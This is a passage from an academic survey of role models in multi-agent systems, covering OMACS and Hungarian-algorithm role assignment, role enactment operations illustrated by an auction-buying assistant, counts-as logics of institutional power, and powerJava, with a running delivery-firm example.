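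Trying every assignment quickly becomes impractical here as well. With 20 agents and four roles that need three players each, there are about 47 billion ways to fill the roles. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by converting the problem into the standard assignment problem, in which each agent gets exactly one position and each position exactly one agent. One way is to give a role that needs three players three identical columns, and to add columns of zeros for agents that stay idle. The Kuhn-Munkres (Hungarian) algorithm then finds the best solution. According to *SCRAM* (MacAlpine, 2015), it runs in O(n³) time, where n is the number of agents or positions; for 20 agents, n³ is 8,000. In numerical experiments, Zhu and colleagues found their method significantly faster than exhaustive search.

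The same algorithm can replace the exhaustive search in OMACS if each agent may play only one role and pursue only one goal, and the value is the default sum. A designer can then score each agent for each goal by its best role and solve the standard problem. Without any policies the task is easier still, since the designer can settle each goal separately. The search is exponential because OMACS allows arbitrary policies and value functions. For example, a rule that two particular agents must not work at the same time concerns two assignments at once, so a designer cannot express it by changing one agent's score for one role.

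Later work deals with changes to the group and its assignments. Adding an agent and a position gives the matrix another row and column. Wang (2019), in *Improving group role assignment problem by incremental assignment algorithm*, starts from the old optimal solution, so a single addition requires one more stage of the Hungarian algorithm. That stage takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³ for solving the problem again. Zhu and Zhou (2012), in *Efficient Role Transfer Based on Kuhn-Munkres Algorithm*, use the same algorithm to move agents between roles. Zhu (2017) also wrote a program for a variant that includes the agents' own preferences, which the basic problem leaves out.

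The basic problem has no entry condition, since a score of 0 adds nothing to the total but does not prevent an assignment. If the team needed three rescuers, the only solution would include bot3, which has no gripper. OMACS rules this out by requiring every assignment to have a positive potential. A modeller can add the same restriction to group role assignment, without significantly more computation, by giving forbidden pairs a large negative score and rejecting any solution that contains one.

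### What scores add, and what the numbers mean

All three robots have some sensing and some mobility, so all three satisfy a strict entry condition for the searcher role. Scores give the team a reason to choose bot3 at first and bot2 later. They also let the team act before an agent fails completely, whereas under a strict condition nothing changes until the sensor stops working. Scores also show how much the team loses when an agent declines. Here the damaged sensor reduces the value of the best assignment from 1.50 to 1.45, a small loss because the team has a good substitute.

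These benefits depend on meaningful scores, but the models mostly take them as given. In OMACS, each agent calculates its own *possesses* scores, and DeLoach and colleagues require it to report them correctly. They also assume that agents accept their assignments and try to carry them out. These assumptions are reasonable for a team of robots with a single owner, but not for an open system, where an agent could get a desirable role by exaggerating its scores.

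Capabilities are hard to score even when agents report them honestly. A camera can have a long range and poor accuracy, and OMACS requires the designer to reduce both to a single number. A thesis from Zhu's university, *Practical approaches to complex role assignment problems in role-based collaboration*, discusses the difficulty of connecting evaluation methods with real problems. An alternative to setting scores by hand is to tune the functions that calculate them. In *Dependency Structure Search Bayesian Optimization for Decision Making Models* (2023), each role has an adjustable function that calculates an agent's affinity for the role from the agent's current state, and the system chooses the assignment with the highest total affinity. Tuning these functions requires a way to measure how well the team performs.

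Adding scores also requires a common scale across roles. After the damage to bot3, the best assignment has bot2 searching and bot1 rescuing. Suppose the designer had been stricter about rescuing and halved every rescuing score. The robots would rank the same within each role, but the best assignment would now have bot1 searching and bot2 rescuing, with a total of 1.10 against 1.075 for the original assignment. The best assignment therefore depends on how a point of searching compares with a point of rescuing, which nobody can determine by testing sensors and grippers.

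A sum also allows an excellent player in one role to make up for a poor one in another. That suits a team whose goals are independent, but not one that fails if any member fails. MacAlpine describes a rule for assigning positions to simulated football players. It compares assignments by the longest distance any player has to run, and breaks ties by the next longest. In OMACS, a designer could similarly maximise the lowest score in the team.

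Capabilities do not always add up across a group of agents either. OMACS lets an organisation act as a single agent in a larger one, with every capability that any of its members has. The members may have all the required capabilities between them but be unable to combine them, as can also happen when a team fills one role in OperA. DeLoach and colleagues leave the designer to decide how to score such a combined agent. They were still working on how several capabilities combine into a new one, such as searching, carrying and communicating into rescuing.

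### Roles that add no capability

DeLoach and colleagues compare roles to posts in a company, which come with rights as well as responsibilities. But their formal definition of a role contains only a name and a scoring function. The function possesses(a, c) depends on the agent and the capability but not on the role, so an agent has the same capabilities whatever role it plays. In the delivery firm, Ana can approve a route only as supervisor, and OMACS cannot express this directly.

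Scores may change over time, so a designer could raise Ana's score for approving routes when she becomes supervisor. But if she is also a driver, she would then have the capability in that role too. The supervisor role also could not require the capability to approve routes, because Ana would need it before she could get the role that provides it.

Group role assignment has the same limit, because the qualification matrix rates agents' suitability before they take their roles. In Zhong and DeLoach's extension, playing a role changes an agent, but only through attributes such as workload and fatigue. A reviewer who takes on another paper may write worse reviews, but gains no power to accept or reject a paper.

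## Enacting a role as taking on its goals and rules

A qualification score ranks an agent for a role but does not describe how the agent changes once it has the role. Dastani, Dignum and Dignum (2003) study this change in *Role-assignment in open agent societies*, asking when an agent can enact a role and how its internal workings must change when it enters an open system. Their example is a personal assistant program that buys things on the internet for its owner and temporarily becomes a buyer in an online auction.

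By 2004 the account had four operations that an agent could perform on a role: enact, activate, deactivate and deact. Their formal semantics was meant as a basis for agent programming languages such as 3APL, where a programmer writes an agent as a set of beliefs, goals, plans and rules.

### What the agent takes on

A role in this account is a bundle of information, objectives and rules. In simplified notation,

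r = (I*ᵣ*, O*ᵣ*, N*ᵣ*).

For the buyer, I*ᵣ* might contain the fact that bids rise in steps of €5. O*ᵣ* might contain the objectives that every call for bids gets an answer and that the auctioneer is paid for every lot won. N*ᵣ* might contain the rule "when the auctioneer calls for bids, bid if the next step is within your limit, and otherwise pass".

A role-enacting agent has five parts:

(B, O, P, N, t)

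- B is the set of its beliefs.
- O is the set of its objectives, both its own and those of its roles.
- P is the set of plans that it has made to reach them.
- N is the set of its rules, again its own and those of its roles.
- t is its type, which determines whether its own objectives or those of the role come first.

An agent has to keep track of where its objectives, plans and rules come from. If an assistant has the objective of getting a camera for its owner, and the role of buyer also includes that objective, the assistant should keep it after leaving the auction.

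This is very different from the role-enacting agent in the Logic of Agent Organizations, which is just an agent-role pair with a set of facts that it controls.

### An assistant at an auction

Suppose the assistant's owner wants a second-hand camera for at most €200, and also a train ticket. The assistant goes through the four operations in order.

1. **Enact.** The evening before the auction, the assistant takes on the role of buyer. It adds the role's information to its beliefs and stores the role's objectives and rules, but does not act on them yet.
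2. **Activate.** When the auction opens, the assistant brings the stored objectives and rules into use. The auctioneer calls for bids, and the assistant plans to bid €105.
3. **Deactivate.** The bidding passes €200, so the assistant drops out, and the camera goes for €210. The assistant stops acting as a buyer but keeps the role for the next auction.
4. **Deact.** The owner decides against auctions. The assistant gives up the role and deletes its objectives and rules.

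| Moment | Beliefs | Objectives in use | Plans | Buyer's objectives and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | limit of €200 | camera, ticket | none | absent |
| After enact | limit, steps of €5 | camera, ticket | none | stored |
| After activate | limit, steps of €5 | camera, ticket, answer calls, pay for lots won | bid €105 | in use |
| After deactivate | limit, steps of €5, sale at €210 | camera, ticket | none | stored |
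| After deact | limit, steps of €5, sale at €210 | camera, ticket | none | absent |

The type is not in the table because none of the operations changes it.

Separating enact from activate lets the model represent an agent that has a role but is not acting in it, which the enactment relation cannot express. Between the evening and the opening of the auction, for example, the assistant is a buyer but is not acting as one, like a driver on a day off. The Logic of Agent Organizations represents the driver's day off only indirectly, as a lack of transitions with the driver's label.

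### Consistency instead of capability

An agent can enact a role if the role is consistent with the agent's own attitudes. For beliefs, B and I*ᵣ* must be jointly consistent. If the assistant believes that the auction house never delivers what it sells, and the role's information includes the claim that it always does, the assistant cannot become a buyer there until it gives up that belief. Rules can also conflict. An assistant whose owner has forbidden it to disclose a home address cannot take on a rule that requires every buyer to disclose one.

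The role must also be internally consistent. A programme committee role that both requires and forbids its player to review the same paper is unsuitable for every agent.

An agent can meet this entry condition without meeting the one in the Logic of Agent Organizations, and vice versa. Under that logic, Ana cannot be the delivery firm's mechanic because she does not control van repair. Under the condition here, she can take on the mechanic's objectives and rules if they do not contradict her own, although she may then fail at every repair. Ben, who can repair vans, would be excluded here if he had a firm rule against working with one of the required solvents. An organisation that cares about results would presumably want both tests.

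The two tests also differ in who can carry them out. A gatekeeper can give an applicant a trial run to see whether it recognises colours, but only the applicant or its programmer can reliably check whether a role is consistent with the applicant's private beliefs.

Taking on a role's rules can also make the two tests harder to tell apart. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues let an agent judge its own capabilities by searching its program for a method. If the buyer's rules include a bidding procedure, an assistant that lacked one would find it in its program after enacting the role. A designer who combines the accounts must therefore decide whether the agent inspects itself before or after loading the rules, because the capability test would be much easier to pass afterwards.

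Consistency determines which roles an agent may take, but gives it no reason to take one. In AORTA, the component that adds organisational reasoning to an existing agent, that reason comes from the agent's goals. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes a version in which a role becomes an option if the agent can enact it given its goals, and leaving becomes an option once the role is fulfilled or no longer useful. The assistant would consider becoming a buyer because it wants a camera, and would consider leaving once it had one. The 2017 version instead checks whether the role's objectives match what the agent can achieve.

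### Why only one role is active at a time

An agent may enact several roles, but only one of them is active at any moment. Suppose the assistant buys cameras and also sells its owner's old lenses. It should keep prices down as a buyer and push them up as a seller. Each role may be consistent with the assistant's own attitudes even though the two roles contradict each other. Because only one role is active at a time, the assistant never has to follow both sets of rules at once.

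Allowing only one active role at a time also keeps the entry test manageable. An agent with ten roles then needs only ten comparisons, each between one role's objectives and rules and the agent's own. If any combination could be active, the agent would have to check that all the roles it might combine were consistent. Checking them in pairs would not be enough, since three rules can be contradictory together even when any two are compatible. Information is an exception because the agent adds it to its beliefs when it enacts a role, so the information from a new role must be consistent with that from every role the agent has already taken on.

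A single active role also makes it clear in which capacity the agent acts. If the assistant sends the auctioneer a price, the assistant's active role shows whether it is a bid or an asking price. The Logic of Agent Organizations handles this with agent-role pairs on transitions, but it lets one agent appear in two roles on the same transition. An agent with one active role cannot do that, so Ana would have to switch back and forth to deliver a parcel as driver and inspect the route as supervisor on the same trip.

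When an agent switches roles, the rules of the dormant role stop operating. So if the auctioneer calls for bids while the assistant is acting as a seller, the buyer's rule about answering calls has no effect. Something outside the buyer role, such as one of the assistant's own rules, has to activate that role when the call comes.

### What remains after leaving

Deacting removes the role's objectives, plans and rules but does not change the agent's beliefs. After the auction, the assistant still knows how bids rise and what the camera sold for. This is realistic, since people who leave a job lose its duties but remember what they learned there. Capabilities given by the role, by contrast, end with it.

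If an agent (B, O, P, N, t) enacts a role r that it does not yet have and deacts it at once, the result is

(B ∪ I*ᵣ*, O, P, N, t).

Entering and then leaving a role changes nothing exactly when I*ᵣ* ⊆ B, meaning the agent already had all the information that came with the role. An assistant that already knew about the steps of €5 would be back where it started. (If the information merely followed from its beliefs, B would grow, but the assistant would not believe anything new.) This assumes that the agent does nothing between entering and leaving. Once it activates the role, it may learn things, spend money or reach some of its own objectives, and leaving does not undo any of that.

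Beliefs left over from an earlier role can affect which roles an agent may take next. Suppose one auction house tells its buyers that a camera is an original, and another tells its buyers that the same camera is a replica. An assistant that has been a buyer at the first house cannot become one at the second, even after leaving the first, unless it gives up the belief that the camera is an original. The order in which an agent takes roles can therefore matter, although the reason would not appear in either organisation's records.

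Leftover beliefs also create a confidentiality problem. An agent that has worked for a seller and knows the lowest acceptable price could deact that role and return as a buyer. If the seller's rules included one against using the price, removing them would make it easier for the agent to exploit what it knows. An organisation that wants the duty of confidentiality to outlast the role has to impose it another way, for example through a contract.

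### Social and selfish players

An agent's own goals can conflict with those of its role even when the two are consistent. Suppose the last bids are due just before noon, and the cheap train tickets usually sell out at about the same time. The assistant can want both an answer to every call and a ticket without contradiction, but must decide which to attend to first.

When the role's objectives conflict with the agent's own, the agent's type determines which take priority. A *social* agent puts the role's objectives first, so the assistant would stay in the auction and risk paying more for the ticket. A *selfish* agent puts its own first, so the assistant would book the ticket and perhaps miss the final call. Both types of agent have enacted the same role, with the same information, objectives and rules.

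The Logic of Agent Organizations leaves this difference out by assuming that role players always pursue the role's objectives. Dignum and Dignum accept that real agents may choose differently depending on their other commitments and preferences, and say the 2003 work could be added to their logic to account for this.

"Selfish" is slightly misleading here, because it refers to where an objective comes from and not to who benefits from it. A delivery driver who abandons the round to help at a road accident plays the role selfishly if helping is the driver's own objective and not the firm's. A guard who carries out a cruel order against personal conviction plays the role socially.

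The two types of agent behave alike as long as an agent's own goals do not conflict with those of its role. An organisation that observes its members only when there is no conflict therefore learns little about how they will behave when there is one. A trial run before admission has the same weakness, unless the gatekeeper finds out the applicant's own goals and sets up a conflict with them.

A fixed order of priority is also a crude description of most players. Many people would put their work first on an ordinary day but not when a child is ill, and many would put themselves first until a penalty becomes likely. To represent this, a player's type would have to depend on how much is at stake on each side, rather than being simply social or selfish.

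### The organisation's consent

In this account, enacting and deacting are operations that an agent performs on itself. In practice, joining or leaving an organisation usually also needs the organisation's consent, which none of the four operations represents. Omitting consent keeps the operations simple but produces odd results in places.

Suppose the assistant wins the camera for €150 and deacts the role before paying. The objective of paying for every lot won came with the role, so it disappears from the assistant's state, although the auctioneer still expects €150. In a model that includes the organisation, the organisation could refuse to let the buyer leave the role until it has paid, or let it leave and keep the debt on record.

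Similarly, an agent can take on a role without the organisation recognising it. An assistant that has enacted the role of buyer has the buyer's objectives and follows the buyer's rules, but the auctioneer may not know about it and may ignore its bids. A complete model therefore needs both the agent's own record of its roles and the organisation's enactment relation, since the two can disagree.

OperA's admission protocol could supply the missing half. The assistant would first check that the role is consistent with its own attitudes and then apply to the gatekeeper. It would enact the role only after the gatekeeper agreed, and deact it only after the organisation released it from the contract. It could still decide for itself when to activate and deactivate the role, as long as it met its obligations.

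### What the inside view explains, and at what price

An outside view can record that two buyers behave differently but cannot explain why. If the model includes the agent's own objectives and type, it can predict that the selfish assistant will miss the final call when tickets are scarce and answer it on other days. This inside view also explains why a capable agent may refuse a role, and why an agent that has held a role before may behave differently from a newcomer. These predictions and explanations do not follow from a list of the facts that an agent controls.

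The operations add and remove beliefs, objectives and rules, so they assume that an agent stores these as separate items that a program can change. A bidding program that only raises the price by €5 until it reaches a limit has no set of objectives for a role to add to. A human buyer has beliefs and aims, but nobody can insert a rule into a person or delete it when the person leaves. Even an agent that uses AORTA must already have beliefs, goals and practical reasoning rules, according to *Model Checking AORTA*.

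This is hard to reconcile with open systems, the main motivation for the four operations, because the designer of an open system does not know how its members work internally. In their work on knowledge sharing, Dignum and colleagues treat an agent's reasons for wanting a role as irrelevant to the design of the society, but add that the agent still needs a mechanism for incorporating the role.

The two positions are compatible because they serve different users of the model. The auction house has to describe buyers by what they do. The programmer of the assistant knows exactly how it works and needs a way to make it behave as a buyer today and perhaps as a seller next week. The inside view is useful to that programmer even if every other bidder has a completely different design. However, it cannot guarantee to the auction house how strangers will behave, and it is less necessary in a closed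 system.

*Modularity in Agent Programming Languages* (Dastani, Mol and Steunebrink, 2008) proposes a general kind of module for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, and illustrates it in an extended version of the language 2APL. The module can implement a role or an agent's profile, so programmers don't need a special construct for roles. It also supports encapsulation, the practice of keeping related parts of a program together and hiding them from the rest. This gives programmers another way to handle what an agent learns in a role. If they kept the beliefs from the role inside its module, deleting the module would delete them too. The former seller's agent would then no longer know the lowest acceptable price, but it would also forget that the camera sold for €210, which its owner might have wanted to know.

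## Roles as grants of institutional power

An assistant that has loaded a buyer's objectives and rules still cannot bid unless the auction house treats its messages as bids. Several logicians and computer scientists regard this official standing as the main thing a role adds. On their view, a role gives its player institutional power, which is the standing to bring about official facts. This power comes from the organisation's rules and does not depend on the player's internal workings.

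### When one act counts as another

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a logic for such rules in 1996. As Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, presents it, the basic formula is φ ⇒ₛ ψ, which means that φ counts as ψ under the rules of institution s. Usually both sides describe actions:

E(a) φ ⇒ₛ E(b) ψ

E is the "brings it about" operator, with the agent in brackets. Agent a brings about φ, which is the means by which agent b establishes ψ. Agent b may be the institution itself. If Ana's signature on an order commits the delivery firm to buying a van, then a is Ana, φ is the signed order, b is the firm and ψ is the purchase.

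Another operator separates what an institution recognises from what is true. Rₛφ means that φ is the case according to the rules of s. Neither Rₛφ → φ nor φ → Rₛφ is valid, since a registry can list a dead man as alive, and many facts never reach a registry at all. Jones and Sergot connect the two operators with two principles:

1. If φ ⇒ₛ ψ, then Rₛ(φ → ψ).
2. If φ ⇒ₛ ψ and φ is true, then Rₛφ.

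Suppose a supervisor's signature counts as approval of a route, and Ana, the supervisor, signs. By principle 2, the firm recognises that the supervisor has signed. By principle 1, it recognises that if the supervisor has signed, the route is approved. Ordinary inference applies to what an institution recognises, so the firm recognises the route as approved.

The conclusion is always relative to one institution. In Carmo's example, a group of Mafia killers adopts the code that when one kills, all kill. Within the group, a killing by one member then counts as a killing by all, but a court may not count it that way.

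The derivation allows no exceptions. If signing counts as approving, then signing at gunpoint does too, because it is still signing. The modeller therefore has to write every exception into the left side of the rule. *A computational framework for institutional agency* instead models institutional power in a non-monotonic logic, in which further information can overturn a conclusion.

### Acting in a role

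Carmo argues that one cannot judge an act, or work out its effects, without knowing the role in which the agent performed it. For example, a company's administrator is allowed to drive its car on duty but perhaps not on holiday. Even if the company permits both, it will probably have to pay for a crash only if the administrator was on duty.

The operator for this comes from Carmo's work with Olga Pacheco. Pacheco (2001), in *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes*, based it on the legal concepts of artificial person, mandate and representation. Pacheco proved that the axioms of the resulting logic are sound, and used it to specify real organisations, including a company in Porto and the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence. In this logic,

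E(a:r) φ

means that a, acting in role r, brings it about that φ. Agent a must hold the role, which the logic writes as qual(a:r). An organisation o can also act "as itself", written E(o:o) φ, but it always needs somebody to act for it. Its statute therefore gives some roles the power to represent it in certain matters. If role r represents o with respect to φ, then for every agent a

E(a:r) φ ⇒ₛ E(o:o) φ.

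Carmo uses E(a) φ to mean that a brings about φ in a broad sense, so it is natural to infer E(a) φ from E(a:r) φ, which means that a brings about φ in role r. The Logic of Agent Organizations allows this inference only if the agent has the capability without the role. Carmo's logic needs no such condition, because "brings it about" does not depend on a prior list of capabilities. The reverse inference fails, since an administrator on holiday does many things without acting as administrator.

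Role r has an obligation to bring about φ if, for every agent a that holds r, it is obligatory that a, acting in role r, brings about φ (written E(a:r) φ). Permissions and prohibitions have the same form. The statute can pass the organisation's duties to its posts, for example with a rule that the president, acting as president, must do whatever the organisation must do. The president's contracts create new duties for the organisation, which also pass to its posts.

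The definition gives an odd result when a post is vacant. Anything is true of "every holder" of a role that nobody holds, so the post has every duty and every prohibition at once. The statute may have passed an urgent duty to the president, but nobody has to carry it out.

Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, can also give agents duties that nobody assigned them, because of its rule that whatever follows from an obligatory result is itself obligatory. Suppose Ana has a duty to see to it that Ben delivers a parcel. If Ana sees to it, it follows that Ben delivers the parcel, so Ben would also have a duty to deliver it. Carmo calls this clearly unacceptable and suggests an obligation operator without that rule.

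### One signature and two offices

Suppose Ana is the supervisor of the delivery firm and the president of a cycling club. Each role gives its holder the power to order goods for the organisation. The firm permits its supervisor to order a van, but the club forbids its president to order one. Ana signs an order for a van.

| Ana acts as | Buyer | Status of her act |
|---|---|---|
| supervisor of the firm | the firm | permitted |
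| president of the club | the club | forbidden, but the order stands |
| a private person | Ana | neither organisation's concern |

The permission concerns E(Ana:supervisor) and the prohibition concerns E(Ana:president), so they do not contradict each other. Without roles, both would concern E(Ana), and the same act would be both permitted and forbidden.

The signature alone does not determine which row applies. Carmo writes D(a) φ for what an agent brings about directly, before anyone assigns the act to a role, and lists several rules that an institution might use to assign it:

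- **By type of act.** A notary who signs a legal document always acts as a notary.
- **By place.** Whatever the president of an organisation does inside its building counts as an act of the president.
- **In every role.** An act counts in each role that the agent holds.
- **In permitted roles only.** An act counts in a role if the agent holds the role and the role permits the act.

The rule about place would work if the firm and the club both used it and did not share a building. If an act counts in every role, Ana's one signature makes both the firm and the club buyers. The rule about permitted roles gives the most sensible result, because under it only the firm buys a van.

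But if an institution uses only the rule about permitted roles, a forbidden act never counts as an act in the role, so nobody can break a rule while acting in office. Makinson's priest, who marries a couple against the rules of the church, would not have acted as a priest, and the couple would not be married. The rule would thus remove the difference between power and permission that the theory is meant to preserve.

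People usually signal their role, for example with a uniform or a letterhead. In Carmo's example, the owner of a building shows the document of ownership and then signs the sale. The logic has to distinguish the moments before and after the act, because only the owner can sell the building, and the seller no longer owns it afterwards. Carmo suggests checking the agent's qualification for the role immediately before the act, and adding operators from dynamic logic, which describes the states that an action leads to. Signals can also be false, and Pacheco extends the logic to detect fraud by agents that try to act in a role.

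### Roles as parts of an institution

Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, identify three properties of roles: a role depends on its institution for its definition, gives its player powers, and can itself play other roles.

Others had already observed that nobody can define "student" without mentioning schools. Boella and van der Torre go further and require the definition of the institution to contain the definition of the role. The constitution of a presidential state defines the office of president, and without that office it would define a different kind of state. A role's powers also come from the institution's definition, because an institution is not a material thing and agents can affect it only through acts that its rules recognise.

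An earlier paper by Boella and van der Torre, *Structuring Organizations by Means of Roles Using the Agent Metaphor*, differs somewhat in emphasis. In it, an organisation can restructure itself and continue to exist. If a firm abolishes the post of supervisor, the firm's definition changes, but most people would say it is still the same firm.

The director of a department is an example of a role with institutional powers. The director's signature on a purchase order commits the department to pay. The director can also accept new responsibilities, which changes the director's own role, or give an employee a command, which adds an obligation to the employee's role.

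Their formal model contains an example with a real agent A, an institution O and a role B that A plays. Agent A has two possible actions:

- Action x₁ creates the official fact r, which adds a belief to the institution. A can thus express the institution's opinion.
- Action x₂ creates the official fact s, which adds a goal to role B. A can thus commit the role to something new.

For the director, x₂ might be a promise made at a meeting to finish a project by June. Every later director would inherit that goal, because it belongs to the role.

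Boella and van der Torre describe roles as agents, with responsibilities as their goals, so that roles can play other roles. Carmo insists that roles are not agents and do not act. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Boella and van der Torre intend a metaphor and agree that only real agents act in the world. But the two models give different results when someone new takes over a post. Suppose Ana is an employee and leads a project, and Ben takes over her post as employee. In Carmo's logic, Ana held two separate roles, so somebody still has to make Ben project leader. In Boella and van der Torre's model, the post of employee can itself play the role of project leader, so Ben gets both roles. That result suits a mayor who chairs a board by virtue of office, but it suits a project leader less well if the firm chose that person for a particular skill.

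Two details of the formal model need repair. First, the definition of a role's power requires an action that belongs to the role, but only real agents have actions in the model. Taken literally, the definition gives no role any power. It should refer to the player's actions instead. Second, a player may itself be a role, so a role could play itself, with no real agent to act in it. The model should require every chain of players to end in a real agent. The earlier paper avoids this second problem because it lets only real agents play roles.

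Boella and van der Torre also require that an agent playing a role be able to perform the acts that count as acts of the institution. For example, a supervisor who approves routes by signing them must be able to sign. They treat it as a separate question whether the agent's beliefs and motives suit the role.

### Requirements and powers in powerJava

Baldoni, Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Introducing Ontologically Founded Roles in Object Oriented Programming*, turned this analysis into powerJava, an extension of the programming language Java. A Java program consists largely of objects, which hold data and have operations called methods. A role in powerJava has two lists of methods: the *requirements*, which an object must already have to play the role, and the *powers*, which it receives by playing it. In their school example, an object must be able to supply a name and a social security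 number to play the role of student, and it receives the power to take exams.

The same construction for the delivery firm looks roughly like this:

```
interface Signatory { Signature sign(Route route); }

role Supervisor playedby Signatory {
    void approve(Route route);
}

class Firm {
    private Register approvals;

    class SupervisorImpl realizes Supervisor {
        public void approve(Route route) {
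            approvals.add(route, that.sign(route));
        }
    }
}

firm.new SupervisorImpl(ana);
((firm.SupervisorImpl) ana).approve(route7);
```

The requirement is `sign` and the power is `approve`. The word `that` refers to whoever plays the role, so `approve` calls Ana's own `sign` method and then enters the result in the firm's register. The last two lines make Ana a supervisor and have her approve a route in that role.

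The register is private, so code outside the class `Firm` cannot change it. The role can change it because the role is defined inside that class. Definitional dependence thus becomes a rule of the programming language, and this rule lets the role give Ana access to the register.

The last line also names the firm and the role, so nobody has to work out later what capacity Ana acted in. In the example by Baldoni and colleagues, George teaches at both Harvard and MIT. The method that returns his name gives "George, teacher at Harvard" in one role and "George, teacher at MIT" in the other. A programming language can require this information at every call, but people who sign documents often leave it out.

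powerJava has no prohibitions. An object without the role has no `approve` method to call, and an object with the role can always call it. Like a file system that refuses unauthorised commands, the language therefore has no place for a forbidden approval that still stands.

The school example also shows that a designer can easily forget a requirement. According to Baldoni and colleagues, the teacher's power to evaluate homework relies on the player's own method for reading it. But their code requires teachers to supply only a name and a social security number, so an object could qualify as a teacher without being able to read homework.

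### Whether approving is a new capability

When Ana approves a route, she might be using a capability she did not have as a driver. Or she might be using her old capability to sign, and her signature now counts as approval.

The argument that a role adds a new capability is based on results. As a driver, Ana can sign papers, but her signature does not get a route approved. "Approved" and "signed" are different facts, so if capability means control over a fact, the post that lets her approve routes has given her a new capability. The Logic of Agent Organizations describes it this way, and an organisation that cares only about results needs no more detail. Some roles also change what their players can physically do. A supervisor who receives the key to a cabinet can now open it, and this does not depend on any rule about what counts as what. *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent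 Systems* (Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, 2005) accordingly lists resources and institutional power as two separate kinds of capability that a role may call for.

On the other reading, the role changes the official consequences of Ana's signature but nothing about Ana herself. This explains why a supervisor must already be able to sign, and why she gains the power on appointment, without any training. It also explains why the same signature can bind the firm in one role and the cycling club in another.

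The readings lead to different formal models. On the first, the modeller adds "approved" to the set of facts that Ana controls as supervisor, and nothing connects this fact to signing. On the second, the model contains a rule:

D(a) signed ∧ qual(a:supervisor) ⇒ₛ E(a:supervisor) approved

Her control over approval then follows from her control over signing. In the model of Marino and colleagues, an agent can also exercise the same power through any of several alternative actions, so a firm could accept either a signature or a click on a screen.

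The models also differ on whether the power to bring about a fact includes the power to undo it. In the Logic of Agent Organizations, an agent that controls a fact also controls its negation, so a supervisor who can approve a route can also withdraw the approval. A counts-as rule grants power in one direction only. A priest may have the power to marry a couple but not to divorce them, and a firm that wants its supervisors to be able to withdraw approvals needs another rule.

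The most important difference is that the Logic of Agent Organizations lets a modeller include any fact in what a role adds, even "the van is repaired". Ana could then repair vans simply because the firm had appointed her to a post. With a counts-as rule, her appointment can at most make the firm *recognise* the van as repaired when she signs a form. Since Rₛφ does not imply φ, the van may still be broken. This gap does not matter for approvals, because a route is approved in the firm if the firm recognises it as approved.

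The second reading is therefore better for approvals and other official facts. One can still recover the first as a summary, by listing the acts Ana can already perform and adding the official facts they count as when she is supervisor. But the first reading is right for keys, passwords and tools, where the role changes what the player can physically do.

The distinction is harder to see in software, where an official fact may be just an entry in a register. In powerJava, `approve` calls Ana's old method and also accesses data that she could not change before. The distinction becomes visible again if a programming error lets Ben write to the register without being supervisor. The register will then contain an approval, but under the counts-as rule Ben has approved nothing.

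Delegating a task does not by itself give the other agent the power to perform it. If Ana puts Ben, the driver, in charge of approving routes, his signature still does not count as approval. Grossi and colleagues note that delegating a task may also require empowering the other agent, for example with a suitable document, and that an organisation should therefore specify who can empower whom. They leave this to future work and assume that all agents already have the capabilities their roles need.

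### Offices that forbid

Roles can also restrict the agents who hold them. Suppose a firm wants its auditors to make no payments. In the Logic of Agent Organizations, it cannot take that capability away from them, but in Pacheco and Carmo's logic it can at least forbid the payments.

A prohibition attached to the role of auditor is too weak, however. By definition it covers only what an agent does *as auditor*. If Ana is both auditor and accountant, she can still pay bills as accountant, which is exactly what the firm wanted to prevent. The firm has several better options:

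- It can forbid anyone who holds the office of auditor to make payments in any capacity. Formally, the prohibition then concerns E(a) and not E(a:auditor).
- It can declare the two roles incompatible, so that nobody may hold both. The logic has a way to express such relations between roles.
- It can remove the power, by excluding auditors from the rule under which an employee's signature counts as a payment order.

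If Ana breaks a prohibition, the supplier gets the money and Ana may face a sanction. If the firm has removed her power, her signature has no effect and the supplier gets nothing. A firm might prefer the prohibition when it cannot expect outsiders to know its internal rules, and remove the power when a payment would be hard to recover. Pacheco (2004), in *Autonomy in an organizational context*, argues that an organisation can generally work without making deviations impossible. It can describe the behaviour it expects from each role and set sanctions for agents that deviate.

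A prohibition on one role may also create a duty for another. Carmo considers a hospital rule that patients have no right to access their own medical records. The rule could mean only that doctors may read the records and patients may not, or it could also require doctors to prevent patients from reading them.

On either interpretation, a doctor who is also a patient at the hospital presents a problem. If the permission for doctors covers all records, this person may read their own record as a doctor but not as a patient. The hospital could keep that permission and rely on its rules for deciding which role the doctor was in when opening the file. Otherwise it has to limit the doctors' permission to other people's records.

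## When a capability is missing, lost or gained through another role

The accounts differ when a candidate falls slightly short of a post's requirements, when a driver loses a capability while in the post, and when one post requires a power that only another post gives. The delivery firm can illustrate all three cases.

### A candidate with four of five capabilities

The firm now requires its drivers to control five facts: the van is loaded, the parcel is delivered, the customer has a receipt, the van is refuelled and the day's log is complete. Carla controls all of them except the receipt, because she cannot work the handheld printer.

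In the Logic of Agent Organizations (LAO), Carla cannot be a driver in any state, because she lacks a capability the role requires (cn(driver) is not a subset of c(Carla)). The firm can still make her a member without a role. Her four capabilities then count towards the firm's capabilities, because Dignum and Dignum pool those of all members. But she cannot use any of them, because only an agent in a role can influence a transition.

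The set cn can differ between states, so a modeller can describe a firm that drops the receipt requirement in December. That waiver applies to every candidate, because cn depends on the role and the state but not on the agent. In OperA, a clause in Carla's social contract could exempt only her from the requirement.

OperA's gatekeeper rejects Carla under the strict norm but admits her if four capabilities are enough. In that case, she is in violation from her first day unless she has a waiver. A gatekeeper that admits her despite the strict norm also commits a violation, but Carla is still a driver because the norm forbids the admission without making it void.

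If capability is a score, the result depends on how the scoring function treats a missing capability. Suppose Carla has four of the five capabilities and scores 0.9 for each, while Ben has all five and scores 0.7 for each.

| Candidate | OMACS default | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, if she scores 0 for receipts | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Carla, if she scores 0.05 for receipts | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
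| Ben | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The OMACS default excludes Carla if she cannot issue receipts, but ranks her above Ben if she can issue very few. The geometric mean ranks Ben higher in both cases. A plain average, which OMACS does not allow, would rank Carla higher in both.

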